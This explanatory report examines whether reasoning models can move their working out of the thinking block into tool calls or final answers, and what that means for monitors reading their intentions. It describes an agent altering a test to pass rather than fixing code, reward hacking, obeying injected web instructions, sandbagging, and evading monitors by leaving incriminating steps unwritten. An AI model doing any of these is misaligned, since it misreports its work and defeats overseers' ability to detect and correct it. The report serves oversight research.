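# Whether AI models can move their reasoning into tool calls or final answers, and what that means for reading their intentions

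## Where a model's reasoning is written and who reads it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this working the model's chain of thought, or CoT. Developers read it, mostly with the help of other AI models, for signs that a system is cheating at its task or planning something its users would object to. This only helps if the working that would reveal those signs appears in the text being read. But a model also writes tool calls, which are commands for software to run, and answers for people to read, and some of its problem-solving could happen there or without any writing at all.

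### From prompting trick to trained behaviour

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more multi-step problems when the prompt contained a few worked solutions to imitate or told the model to think step by step. The models needed no new training, because the extra text gave them somewhere to put intermediate results. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to produce long chains of thought without any such prompt. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process makes whatever text led to good results more likely.

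*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from the main AI companies and several outside institutes, explains why this change matters for safety. When a user prompts an ordinary model to show its reasoning, that reasoning has been under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes. A reasoning model's training mostly scores the result rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training penalises in an answer, "such as intent to misbehave". The paper also calls chains of thought incomplete representations of what the model computes.

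### One stream of tokens

A reasoning model produces a single stream of tokens. The division into thinking, commands and answer comes from special tokens that act as punctuation between the parts. The clearest public example is the format of gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 with weights anyone can download. In this format, which OpenAI (2025) calls harmony, the stream is a series of messages. Each one has a marker that opens it, a short header, a marker that announces the content, the content itself and a marker that closes it. The header names the author of the message and, for messages from the model, one of three channels:

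- *analysis*, which holds the chain of thought;
- *commentary*, which holds most of the commands to outside software;
- *final*, which holds the text meant for the user.

The part of a model's output set aside for reasoning is usually called the thinking block. A tool call is text that software executes, such as a command, a program or a search query. The final answer is the text addressed to the user.

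OpenAI's guide to the format shows the raw output for a sample question, "What is 2 + 2?", as a list of 36 numbers, one per token. In the thinking block, the model restates the question and writes "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." The final answer is "2 + 2 = 4." Both parts encode "2 + 2" as the same sequence of four tokens, numbers 17, 659, 220 and 17. Seven of the 36 tokens are markers. The model writes the labels "analysis" and "final" with tokens from its ordinary vocabulary.

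A separate program, the parser, looks for the markers and routes the text after them to different places. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes the reasoning between the markers as "the same text" as the answer, and its destination as "a learned convention". Training has taught the model to keep scratch work out of the final channel, but the format itself doesn't prevent scratch work from appearing there. Some systems use the same convention to turn thinking off without changing the network. They insert the marker that closes the thinking block before the model has written anything, and the model continues as if the thinking were over.

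The three channels also don't cleanly separate the parts of a model's output. In gpt-oss, calls to customer-defined functions normally go in the commentary channel, but calls to the built-in web browser and Python interpreter normally go in the analysis channel, alongside the reasoning. The commentary channel sometimes also contains a short plan for the user to read before a series of calls. This report counts a Python program in the analysis channel as a tool call because software runs it, but anyone who extracted that whole channel as "the reasoning" would get the program too.

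### How an agent works through a task

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes in a one-sentence thinking block that it needs the weather function. It then writes a header addressed to that function, the argument (the city) in a structured format, and a marker that halts generation. Software outside the model runs the function and appends the result, sunny and 20 degrees, to the record as a new message. The model then starts writing again with the whole record, including its earlier thinking, as its input. It can write more thinking, call another tool or give the final answer. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests.

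Systems differ in how much of a model's reasoning they keep from one user request to the next. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers to drop earlier thinking from the record once the model has given a final answer, while function calls can stay. The model can then still use what it worked out inside a function call, but not what it worked out only in its thinking. Newer commercial models mostly keep earlier reasoning. OpenAI's guide to its hosted reasoning models says that the GPT-5.6 family brings back available reasoning from earlier turns by default, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes similar behaviour for most recent versions.

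Both companies' models can think between tool calls as well as before the first one. According to Anthropic's documentation, reasoning between calls always appears in thinking blocks on most of its recent models. This describes where the format puts reasoning, so whether all of a model's reasoning actually appears there is still an empirical question.

### What users see and what developers keep

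Most people who use these systems never see the raw chain of thought. In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI gives two reasons for not showing it. The raw text may contain harmful content, because OpenAI did not train it to the safety standards of the final answer, and it may reveal instructions the operator wanted to keep private. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, with a second model reviewing the text and blocking harmful material.

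Hosted models reveal less of their reasoning. An OpenAI model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a response. Customers pay for these tokens, and they take up room in the model's input, but the API does not return their text. It can return an encrypted copy for the customer's software to send back with the next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its API returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on its newer models. No setting returns the raw text.

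Several of Anthropic's recent models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. These come back in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and customers using the summary setting cannot tell the two apart. So some text labeled "thinking" was written for a person to read.

Outside researchers can study a model's raw chain of thought only if the model has open weights or its developer cooperates. With ordinary access to a closed model, they read a second model's paraphrase of the reasoning, and either model could be the source of an omission.

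Inside AI developers, most readers of the raw reasoning are automated monitors. A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads part or all of a transcript and flags misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that monitoring could use actions or activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), but that the company has so far also relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI treats the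 ability to monitor its models as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

### Four fates for a step of reasoning

When a step of problem-solving affects what a model does next, the model can write that step in its thinking block. It can instead write it in a tool call or the final answer, which is *displacement*. The step can also take place inside the network without appearing in any text, which is *unverbalised reasoning*. Or the model can write the step in words that make a reader miss the point, which is *obfuscated reasoning*.

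Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing set of tests pass. One test expects a late fee of 15.00, but the program computes 14.50. The fault is in rounding code that many other files depend on, and fixing it would take a while. The agent leaves the code alone and changes the test to expect 14.50. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo cite experiments in which AI models similarly altered a test to make existing code pass instead of fixing the code.

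In every version below the agent makes the same edit and ends with the same reply, "All tests now pass."

| Version | Thinking block | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the thinking block | "Fixing the rounding is a big job. If I change the expected fee to 14.50 the test passes, and the user will only look at whether it passes." | A script that changes 15.00 to 14.50 in the test file |
| Displaced | "One test fails. Open the file." | The same script, with a comment above the edit: "rounding is a big job, change expected fee instead, user only looks at pass/fail" |
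| Unverbalised | "One test fails. Open the file." | The same script with no comment |
| Obfuscated | "The expected fee is out of step with current behaviour. Bring the test into line." | The same script with no comment |

The comment in the displaced version is above the edit because a model writes in order, so text can only help produce what comes after it. If the agent had explained itself in its closing reply, it would have been reporting a decision it had already made. Reasoning can move into a final answer when the model solves the problem there, as when it works through a calculation in front of the user and then states the result.

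Displacement also requires that the model would otherwise have done the work in the thinking block. Programs have comments and answers have explanations for good reasons, and a Python script that adds up a column of figures is an ordinary use of a tool. One transcript can seldom show what the model would otherwise have done, so researchers usually have to compare runs under different conditions. One such condition is running the model without thinking. According to Anthropic's documentation, thinking improves answers that depend on intermediate work, which would otherwise be "compressed into the response itself or skipped". Compressing the work into the response is roughly displacement. Work that seems to be skipped may be unverbalised reasoning or reasoning that never happens.

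The two sentences in the obfuscated version could also come from an honest agent. If the company really had lowered its late fee and nobody had updated the test, an agent that had worked this out might write exactly the same words to explain a correct edit. The unverbalised version also has an innocent counterpart, in which the agent changed the number by habit without thinking about what the user would check. In each case, the two agents differ in the computation behind their words, and the words alone do not reveal it.

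### What a monitor reads, and what it reads for

Monitors differ in how much of the transcript they receive. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes CoT-only monitors, which see the thinking block, from action-only monitors, which see the tool calls and final answers, and full-context monitors, which see everything. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separate reasoning from actions in the same way, counting tool calls and outputs as actions. In the displaced version of the late-fee example, a CoT-only monitor does not see the revealing comment.

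*How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a study of monitors on sabotage tasks, divides the transcript differently. It counts every tool call as an action and all other output as chain of thought, so a CoT-only monitor would see an explanation in the final answer. "CoT-only" can therefore mean different inputs in different papers, which matters when comparing their scores.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers much more than intentions. A program that compared the test file before and after the agent's work would catch the changed fee in all four versions, without determining why the agent changed it. If the rule is that agents must never edit tests, judging the action by its effects is enough.

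Reading a model's intentions means inferring its goals and plans from what it writes. An "intention" here is the goal or plan that best explains what the model does and predicts what it will do next, whether or not models have minds. Korbak and colleagues give examples of how direct the evidence can be. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and an agent that had fallen for instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A payment record for that transfer could look routine, but the agent's reasoning explains why it was made. Because the model writes its reasoning before the tool call, a monitor that reads it in time can stop the payment.

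## How displaced reasoning could defeat a monitor

A monitor that reads only the thinking block depends on the important reasoning appearing there. The design of these networks gives us a good argument that models have to write hard reasoning down somewhere. But the argument doesn't establish where in the transcript that reasoning has to appear, though people sometimes assume it does.

### Why hard problems need written steps

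Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model runs the text so far through the stack from bottom to top, which researchers call a forward pass. At each layer, the computation at one position in the text can use what the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. Information never moves back down the stack during a pass, so a model with L layers can perform at most L steps that each build on the one before. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't raise that limit.

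A model can get around the limit by writing a token. The token joins the input and the next pass reads it at the bottom layer, so a conclusion that took every layer to reach can become the starting point for the next pass. A model that writes k tokens of working before its answer gets L steps from each pass that writes a token and L more from the pass that produces the answer, for a total of (k + 1) × L. With 60 layers, that is 60 steps with no working and 12,060 with 200 tokens of working. Both figures are upper limits, since many tokens in ordinary prose are there for grammar and carry no intermediate result.

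He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study a problem that is much easier to solve with written working. The model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects in a row, each from a fixed set of 60, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. A model that writes down the running result after each item only has to make one small update at a time, while a model that must answer immediately has to combine the whole list in one pass. He and colleagues prove that once the list is long enough, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can't do noticeably better than guessing, which is right about 1 time in 60, regardless of how it was trained. Accuracy drops to the same level if the working is replaced with something unrelated to its content, such as filler tokens.

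Earlier theory covers the opposite question of how much a model gains by writing. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. But according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds much more on sequential problems. For a list of 1,000 rearrangements, those chains would be roughly 10 and 1,000 steps long.

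All of this concerns long inputs. On a short list, a deep enough network can do the whole job in one pass, and how far current models get without writing anything has to be measured. The proof by He and colleagues also assumes that once the working ends, the model produces its answer in a single pass. That fits a one-word answer, but the assumption matters a lot for displacement because a model can write its running results in an answer that runs to several paragraphs. The theorem does not rule this out.

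### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Layers are a rough unit, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, use a stricter unit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the steps in the longest sequence of operations that must happen one after another. Adding up 1,024 numbers counts as 10 steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs, which halves how many remain at each step. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such sequence with no readable text in the middle.

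By one calculation, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662 at the longest input it accepts. The calculation counts every token as readable, so the figure stays the same however much the model writes. If nobody could read the tokens, the sequence of unreadable steps would continue from each pass into the next, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the figure to about 11.7 million.

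A token also carries little information. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse picks each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so each choice carries about 17 bits. The same model holds 2,048 numbers at every position in every layer. Anything the top layer works out can return to the bottom layer only through the chosen token.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for a standard transformer:

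depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is how many numbers the model holds at each position, S is the text length in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per position and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the text length adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Among open-weight models, depth mostly follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. No open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. Designs that run the same layers repeatedly, or that pass internal states forward instead of text, could increase depth much faster.

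Opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues count it, wouldn't change if an agent moved all its working out of the thinking block and into comments in its scripts. They give an agent's whole attempt at a task the same depth as a single pass, provided that text comes between the passes. That text can include notes the agent saves for later and messages to other agents. They also leave out software that a tool call runs, because they don't consider it part of the AI system.

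The number wouldn't register garbled reasoning either. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable because the model learned them mostly from human text, even if later training makes the chain of thought hard to follow. They chose this rule so that a developer can calculate the number before training begins. The number therefore measures how much a model could do between written tokens. Someone still has to check whether the tokens make sense and whether the monitor receives them.

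### The same steps in a different place

Suppose a task needs 6,000 serial steps and the model has 60 layers, so it must write about 100 tokens of reasoning. It could write all 100 in the thinking block, or 10 there and 90 in a comment at the top of a script. With thinking turned off, it could write all 100 in its answer before stating the result. In each case the network gets its 6,000 steps, because each new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, whichever part of the transcript it belongs to.

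Written reasoning can only help a model with what it writes afterward, so reasoning that supports a harmful tool call has to come earlier in the same call, in a previous call, in an earlier message to someone, or in the thinking block. An agent still has many places to put its reasoning, particularly if it makes hundreds of calls.

Tools complicate the kL sum in another way. A program of 30 tokens can loop a million times and return one number, so the model gets the result of a very long calculation while writing very little. This is usually harmless to oversight, and arguably better than the alternative, since a reviewer can read the program and run it again. But we can no longer use the kL sum to estimate how much text to expect, because a hard problem may leave a very short transcript when software does the hard part.

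### Reasoning from need and reasoning from habit

Korbak and colleagues based their 2025 case for reading chains of thought on two reasons a model might write its reasoning down. It may be unable to do the task otherwise (*necessity*), or it may tend to write even when it doesn't need to (*propensity*). A monitor can benefit from either, but necessity supports much more confidence. If a dangerous task requires written reasoning, finding nothing suspicious in the writing is evidence that nothing is wrong. If the model writes only out of propensity, an innocent-looking transcript is weak evidence, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning silently.

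"Chain of Thought Monitorability" sums up the argument from necessity as the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought. The serial-depth argument supports the claim about working memory. The claim about understanding rests on the models' training, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so tend to use words the way people do.

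Where a model does its reasoning matters for safety because the worst harms probably need a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues give the examples of an AI copying its own weights out of a company's computers, or sabotaging work while avoiding detection. They say many of the most severe risks likely need such planning, but leave open whether this is true in general. An AI that people routinely trust with high-stakes decisions might do serious damage with one badly chosen action that took no planning.

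"Chain of thought" has two meanings in this argument. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, which is true of every token the model writes. For a CoT-only monitor, it means only the thinking block. So even if a model has to write out all its hard reasoning, and does so in plain English, it can put that reasoning in tool calls or the final answer, where such a monitor sees none of it.

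The paper lists four ways in which monitorability could fade:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Training that rewards only results gives a model no particular reason to keep its reasoning in legible English, and earlier research found that language models could drift away from it.
- **Grading the reasoning directly.** A developer might reward chains of thought for being short, tidy or inoffensive, and the reasoning might then reflect less faithfully how the model reached its decision.
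- **Indirect pressure.** The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too. Developers could also add pressure without meaning to, by using a monitor to find and fix exploitable training tasks over many training runs.
- **New architectures.** A network that reasons in its internal states over many steps might not need to write its thoughts at all.

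The last of these removes the model's need to write out its reasoning. Direct and indirect pressure mostly weaken its habit of doing so, as might its awareness that something is reading its reasoning. The drift from legible English threatens the assumption that humans can understand what the model writes. The list doesn't include displacement, which requires only that the model write its reasoning elsewhere, such as in a tool call or the final answer. This can happen without a new architecture or any loss of legibility.

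Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much monitoring has succeeded so far because models had to think out loud, and how much because they merely tended to. They warn that monitoring could give a false sense of safety where a model doesn't need to think out loud. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability fell during a training run, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the raw reasoning, because public exposure could push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

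Recent assessments are more pessimistic. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. The researchers still rate chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitoring, but they expect monitoring to degrade where it relies on models needing to write out their reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which weakens that need. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, which makes its habit of reasoning there less dependable.

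### What might push reasoning out of the thinking block

The simplest cause of displaced reasoning is a developer or customer who turns thinking off or allows only a little of it. The problem is no easier, so a model that still has to solve it must do the working in a tool call or the answer. A training penalty on long thinking could have a similar effect, because it wouldn't apply to the same 90 tokens in a script. Korbak and colleagues mention that length penalties might lead a model to skip important steps in its reasoning. Moving those steps elsewhere would also satisfy the penalty, and a monitor that only counted thinking tokens couldn't tell whether the steps had been skipped or moved.

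An agent may also move its reasoning into tool calls because code is a better place for some of it. People working through a messy dataset often think by writing code. They try a query, look at the output and adjust. An agent that learned from human programmers, and then from millions of tasks with a code interpreter, may well do the same. Its thinking block would then get shorter even if it wasn't trying to hide anything.

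In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that the company's approach to monitoring relies on rewarding results during training while trying not to supervise the reasoning behind them. Protecting this separation was the main reason OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought when it released the first version of o1 in 2024.

When a model thinks once and then answers, its reasoning is fairly separate from its output. But an agent today thinks, runs a command, asks a person a question, passes a summary to another AI, and thinks again. Pachocki writes that models' reasoning is "increasingly blended with communicating with people, other AIs, and using tools." Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, since a message to a customer needs to be accurate and a command mustn't delete the wrong files. If the agent works something out while writing the message,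 that reasoning is subject to whatever training applies to messages. Pachocki says this blurs the boundary that OpenAI is trying to preserve.

The blurring could do harm in two ways. Reasoning that moves into a supervised message comes under pressure to look good. And because one network writes everything, habits the model learns in supervised messages could spread to the thinking that remains, which is the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues described. Experiments are needed to show whether training has these effects and how strong they are. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring: the blurred boundary, models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and their growing ability to do without it. Pachocki doesn't estimate how much each contributes to the decline. Pachocki doesn't regard the decline as inevitable, and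 suggests combining chain-of-thought monitors with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

### How much a monitor would lose

Displaced reasoning is still text, so a full-context monitor can read the late-fee agent's revealing comment. Only a monitor limited to the chain of thought misses it completely, and many real systems don't have that limit. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, reads full trajectories, including chains of thought, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

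Displacement could be a serious problem even for a monitor that reads everything, for the reason Pachocki gives. Developers do supervise tool calls and answers, so a model that would write "this is a cheat" in its thinking might write "align test with current behaviour" in a comment that a grader will see. The monitor would then read the relevant passage but find no evidence of the cheat in it.

An invented example separates the two effects. A coding agent cheats on a task in 100 runs. In 80, the edit looks ordinary, but the agent plainly writes down what it is doing and why. In 10, it writes no explanation but deletes the failing test, which anyone who saw the command would notice. In the last 10, neither its words nor its actions reveal the cheating. If each monitor catches every run in which the evidence is in the part of the transcript it receives, the number it catches depends on where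 the 80 explanations are and how frank they remain.

| Where the 80 explanations are | CoT-only monitor | Action-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the thinking block | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 30 move to tool calls or answers and stay frank | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 30 move, and half of those stop being frank | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| All 80 move, and half stop being frank | 0 | 50 | 50 |

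Moving the explanations costs the full-context monitor nothing as long as they stay frank. It loses runs only when the explanations turn bland, and then it loses exactly as many as turn bland. The CoT-only monitor loses the same 30 runs either way. The action-only monitor improves with every frank explanation that moves, so a developer who saw its score rising while the CoT-only score fell would have some reason to suspect displacement. (A change in what the agents were doing could produce the same pattern.)

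Real monitors also overlook things and raise false alarms, and long transcripts make both problems worse. A revealing comment in a 2,000-line script may be harder to find than the same sentence in a short thinking block. Still, actual comparisons resemble the top row of the table more than the bottom one. In OpenAI's tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*, CoT-only monitors did much better than action-only monitors, and full-context monitors did better still, so the thinking block contained much that the actions didn't reveal. Taylor and colleagues likewise treat action-only monitoring as a minimum, which is adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but not sufficient by itself in other cases.

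### Can a plan need writing but not confession?

Even a monitor that reads every word may miss the incriminating part of a model's reasoning. The model must write out some of its reasoning to do a hard task, but that part may be short enough to leave out.

Imagine a bookkeeper who is stealing from an employer and knows that an auditor will read the office notebook. The bookkeeper may still need the notebook to carry out the theft, because it can hold account balances, payment dates, pages of arithmetic, and the names of suppliers who rarely check their statements. But the one fact that would reveal the theft, that the bookkeeper is keeping the money, is easy to remember without writing it down.

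The same thing can happen in the kL sum. A task with 6,000 serial steps can't fit in a pass of 60, so the model has to write. But the thought "the user will only look at whether it passes" might need far fewer than 60 steps. If so, it fits in one pass, and the model doesn't have to write it down, because it can work it out again in each new pass from the same instructions and the same network. The model only has to write out the long part of the work, and much of that would look the same in an honest agent's transcript. Korbak and colleagues concede that on a hard task, the visible reasoning might all look benign while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden.

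OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra conceals one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and inferred that evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks." The notebook case shows a gap in that inference. A model can use written reasoning to help with a hard and harmful task, without any secret code, if the harmful part is small enough to leave out of the text.

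The best reply is that the harmful part of a serious scheme usually isn't small. The bookkeeper has to decide which accounts to use, what to tell a supplier who complains and how to explain a shortfall if the auditor comes early. These decisions depend on one another, so they form a long chain of reasoning that an honest bookkeeper would not need. Similarly, an agent sabotaging a project over several days would have to keep track of what it had already altered, who might notice and what story it had told. By the serial-depth argument, a long enough chain of such reasoning has to pass through text. A monitor is also much more likely to notice suspicious reasoning if it sees the task and the actions as well as the thinking. For example, if an agent's job is to fix a rounding error, a careful study of when the company deletes its access logs is suspicious even if the agent never says why it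 wants to know.

Some evidence supports the reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to two sets of stress tests in which models could do well only by using their chain of thought. Researchers looked for prompts that would let the models keep performing well while a monitor missed what they were doing, but the models struggled to do both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't expect this difficulty to last. A transformer can in theory write hidden messages that no reader can detect, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed.

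The reply is weakest when the dishonest step is a single decision in otherwise normal work. The late-fee agent is one example, since an honest agent might make the same edit. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, may be another. Working out the right answer looks innocent, and deciding not to give it takes very little reasoning. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, where the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it evaded the company's internal monitors only some of the time.

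## Reasoning found in tool calls and answers

In April 2026, a programmer posted *Did I Catch Claude Cheating?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. The programmer was building software that has one company's model audit the answers of another company's model, and wanted a cryptographically signed record of each model's reasoning. Google's Gemini returned long stretches of thinking. Anthropic's Claude returned a short statement of what it was about to do, and the rest of its planning appeared elsewhere in the logs. The post gives two examples of this.

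One example is a status report. In its thinking block, Claude lists what it needs to check and ends with a plan to verify one signature first. It then goes through the same items in an ordinary text block, with headings, before making a tool call.

The other is a Python script that Claude submitted to a tool. It opens with comments in which Claude tries to work out what format a piece of data should be in. One comment starts "Actually, looking at the JSON" and a later one starts "Wait - looking at the verify function". Claude concludes that the text needs to be in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, and the next line loads Python's base64 module.

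The programmer was worried because the thinking block had a signature and the other text didn't. According to the post, Anthropic's interface might have a bug that drops signatures from everything except thinking, or Claude might have learned during training that a risky thought has no consequences if it goes in a code comment. A commenter replied that Anthropic summarises thinking after roughly the first 500 tokens. The programmer answered that these outputs were too short to be summarised, and that summaries should have signatures too.

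According to Anthropic's documentation, only thinking blocks have signatures, so a blank signature on other text is not a sign of concealment. Each signature holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a customer's software sends a thinking block back, Anthropic can use the signature to check that Claude wrote the block. The blank signature field may have come from the programmer's software, since the same text block also has blank fields for thinking and for a tool's ID.

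The commenter's point about summaries matters more because Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude had already worked through the base64 question in its thinking block.

### Copied, moved or just explained

Text outside the thinking block can look like reasoning for several reasons. The model may be repeating a conclusion it reached in its thinking, or explaining finished work to a reader, as programmers do in comments. The text counts as displaced reasoning only if the model is using it to work something out for the first time, instead of doing so in the thinking block.

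The status report in the text block mostly repeats Claude's earlier decisions in a tidier form. Claude had already noted in its thinking block that two of the three items were marked as verified and that it would accept them.

The script comments are a better candidate for displacement. They change course partway through, and the code below them depends on the conclusion they reach. A comment written to explain finished code would normally describe only the final version. Still, Claude could have copied the reasoning from its thinking, or picked up a habit of writing chatty comments. Someone would need the raw thinking block to rule these out, so the post contains one plausible but unconfirmed case of displacement.

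It contains very little evidence that Claude intended to hide anything. The programmer reports that Claude ignored an instruction to use the checking script only on shorter messages, but the comments are about data formats and don't mention that instruction. A tool call would also be an odd place to hide a thought from a customer, who receives tool calls word for word and never sees the raw thinking. The proposed training motive also has a problem. OpenAI, at least, grades its models' outputs while trying not to grade their thinking, and a model trained that way would have more reason to keep a risky thought in the thinking block than to move it into a comment.

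### When a model has no thinking block to use

A simpler possibility is that Claude had nowhere else to do the work. According to the programmer, Claude was responding to a tool result: the checking script had reported a malformed signature, and Claude was trying to correct the message. Some Claude models can't open a thinking block at that point. In a notebook for developers, Anthropic explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks before it requests a tool but doesn't write another thinking block until the user's next message. Among later models, Claude Haiku 4.5 never thinks between tool calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

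When a tool returns something unexpected, a model with this limit has to reason about it in a message or in the next tool call, or not at all. The LessWrong post doesn't name the Claude version, so applying this explanation to that case is a guess.

Ronacher describes older models that, with thinking turned off, reasoned inside commands to bash, a program that runs typed instructions. The commands sent the text to /dev/null, a special file that discards whatever is written to it. They had no effect on the computer and served only to put the reasoning in the transcript, where the model could read it later.

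This is much clearer evidence of replacement than the Python comments are. With thinking off, the model had no thinking block to copy from, and the command did nothing else that needed explaining. Although the output was discarded, the command stays in the transcript with the reasoning in it. Ronacher doesn't name the models or say how often this happened.

### Giving the model a tool for thinking

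Developers sometimes ask for reasoning in a tool call. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, Anthropic published instructions for adding a "think" tool, which a model calls just to write down a thought. *ThinkTool (Think)*, a page that reproduces the prompt for one version, describes the tool as a no-op, a command with no effect, and suggests using it to brainstorm several ways to fix a bug.

Anthropic designed the think tool to let Claude stop between tool calls and consider whether it had the information it needed. Thinking blocks at that time came before the response, when Claude hadn't yet seen what its tools would return. Anthropic recommended the think tool for long chains of tool calls, work that must follow detailed policies, and sequences of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

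Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. On airline tasks, Claude's success rate on a single attempt rose from 37.0% to 57.0% with the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about requests. On the easier retail tasks, it rose from 78.3% to 81.2% with the tool alone. Anthropic also compared 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and found an average improvement of 1.6%. It found no benefit on tasks that needed only one tool call or had few instructions to follow.

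The large airline gain came from the tool and the examples together. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as ordinary thinking blocks, and better than the baseline, which had neither the tool nor thinking blocks. So reasoning in a tool call can improve performance, as the serial-depth argument predicts. But these tests didn't show reasoning moving from the thinking block into a tool call, because the baseline model had no thinking block.

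Anthropic now recommends its built-in thinking over the think tool in most cases. But developers can still give an agent a think tool, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss everything the agent wrote in the tool.

Other developers have encouraged models to put more of their work into code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, includes instructions that tell the model to use Python for "internal reasoning" that the user won't see. One prompt tells it to prefer running code to reasoning in language wherever possible, and to keep its written reasoning brief. The prompt allows up to 20 code executions during a single stretch of thinking.

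In a guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a feature that lets the model write JavaScript that calls tools, passes results from one call to the next and processes them. Without this feature, an agent would have to read each result and decide what to do with it, possibly in a thinking block. With the feature, the model writes some of those decisions in advance as code. A monitor can still read the code, but it has to follow the program's logic to see that the agent will, for example, skip every record with a certain name.

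### Notes written between tool calls

Agents also write short progress messages, which can look like displaced reasoning when they are ordinary explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to have the model begin longer tasks with a brief visible update that acknowledges the request and gives the first step. This update is meant to make the wait feel shorter and needn't contain any reasoning.

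Users can't turn thinking off completely in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lowest setting, "between_tools", removes the thinking before the response but still lets the model write up to one progress update before each tool call. Anthropic doesn't count these updates as reasoning, but the setting makes it harder to distinguish reasoning from other output.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, instead records the progress notes as reasoning. According to *Reasoning*, a page of Inspect's documentation, this happens when a researcher asks for no reasoning from Sonnet 5.5, because that request selects this setting. Someone counting words of reasoning in such a test would be counting messages meant for users.

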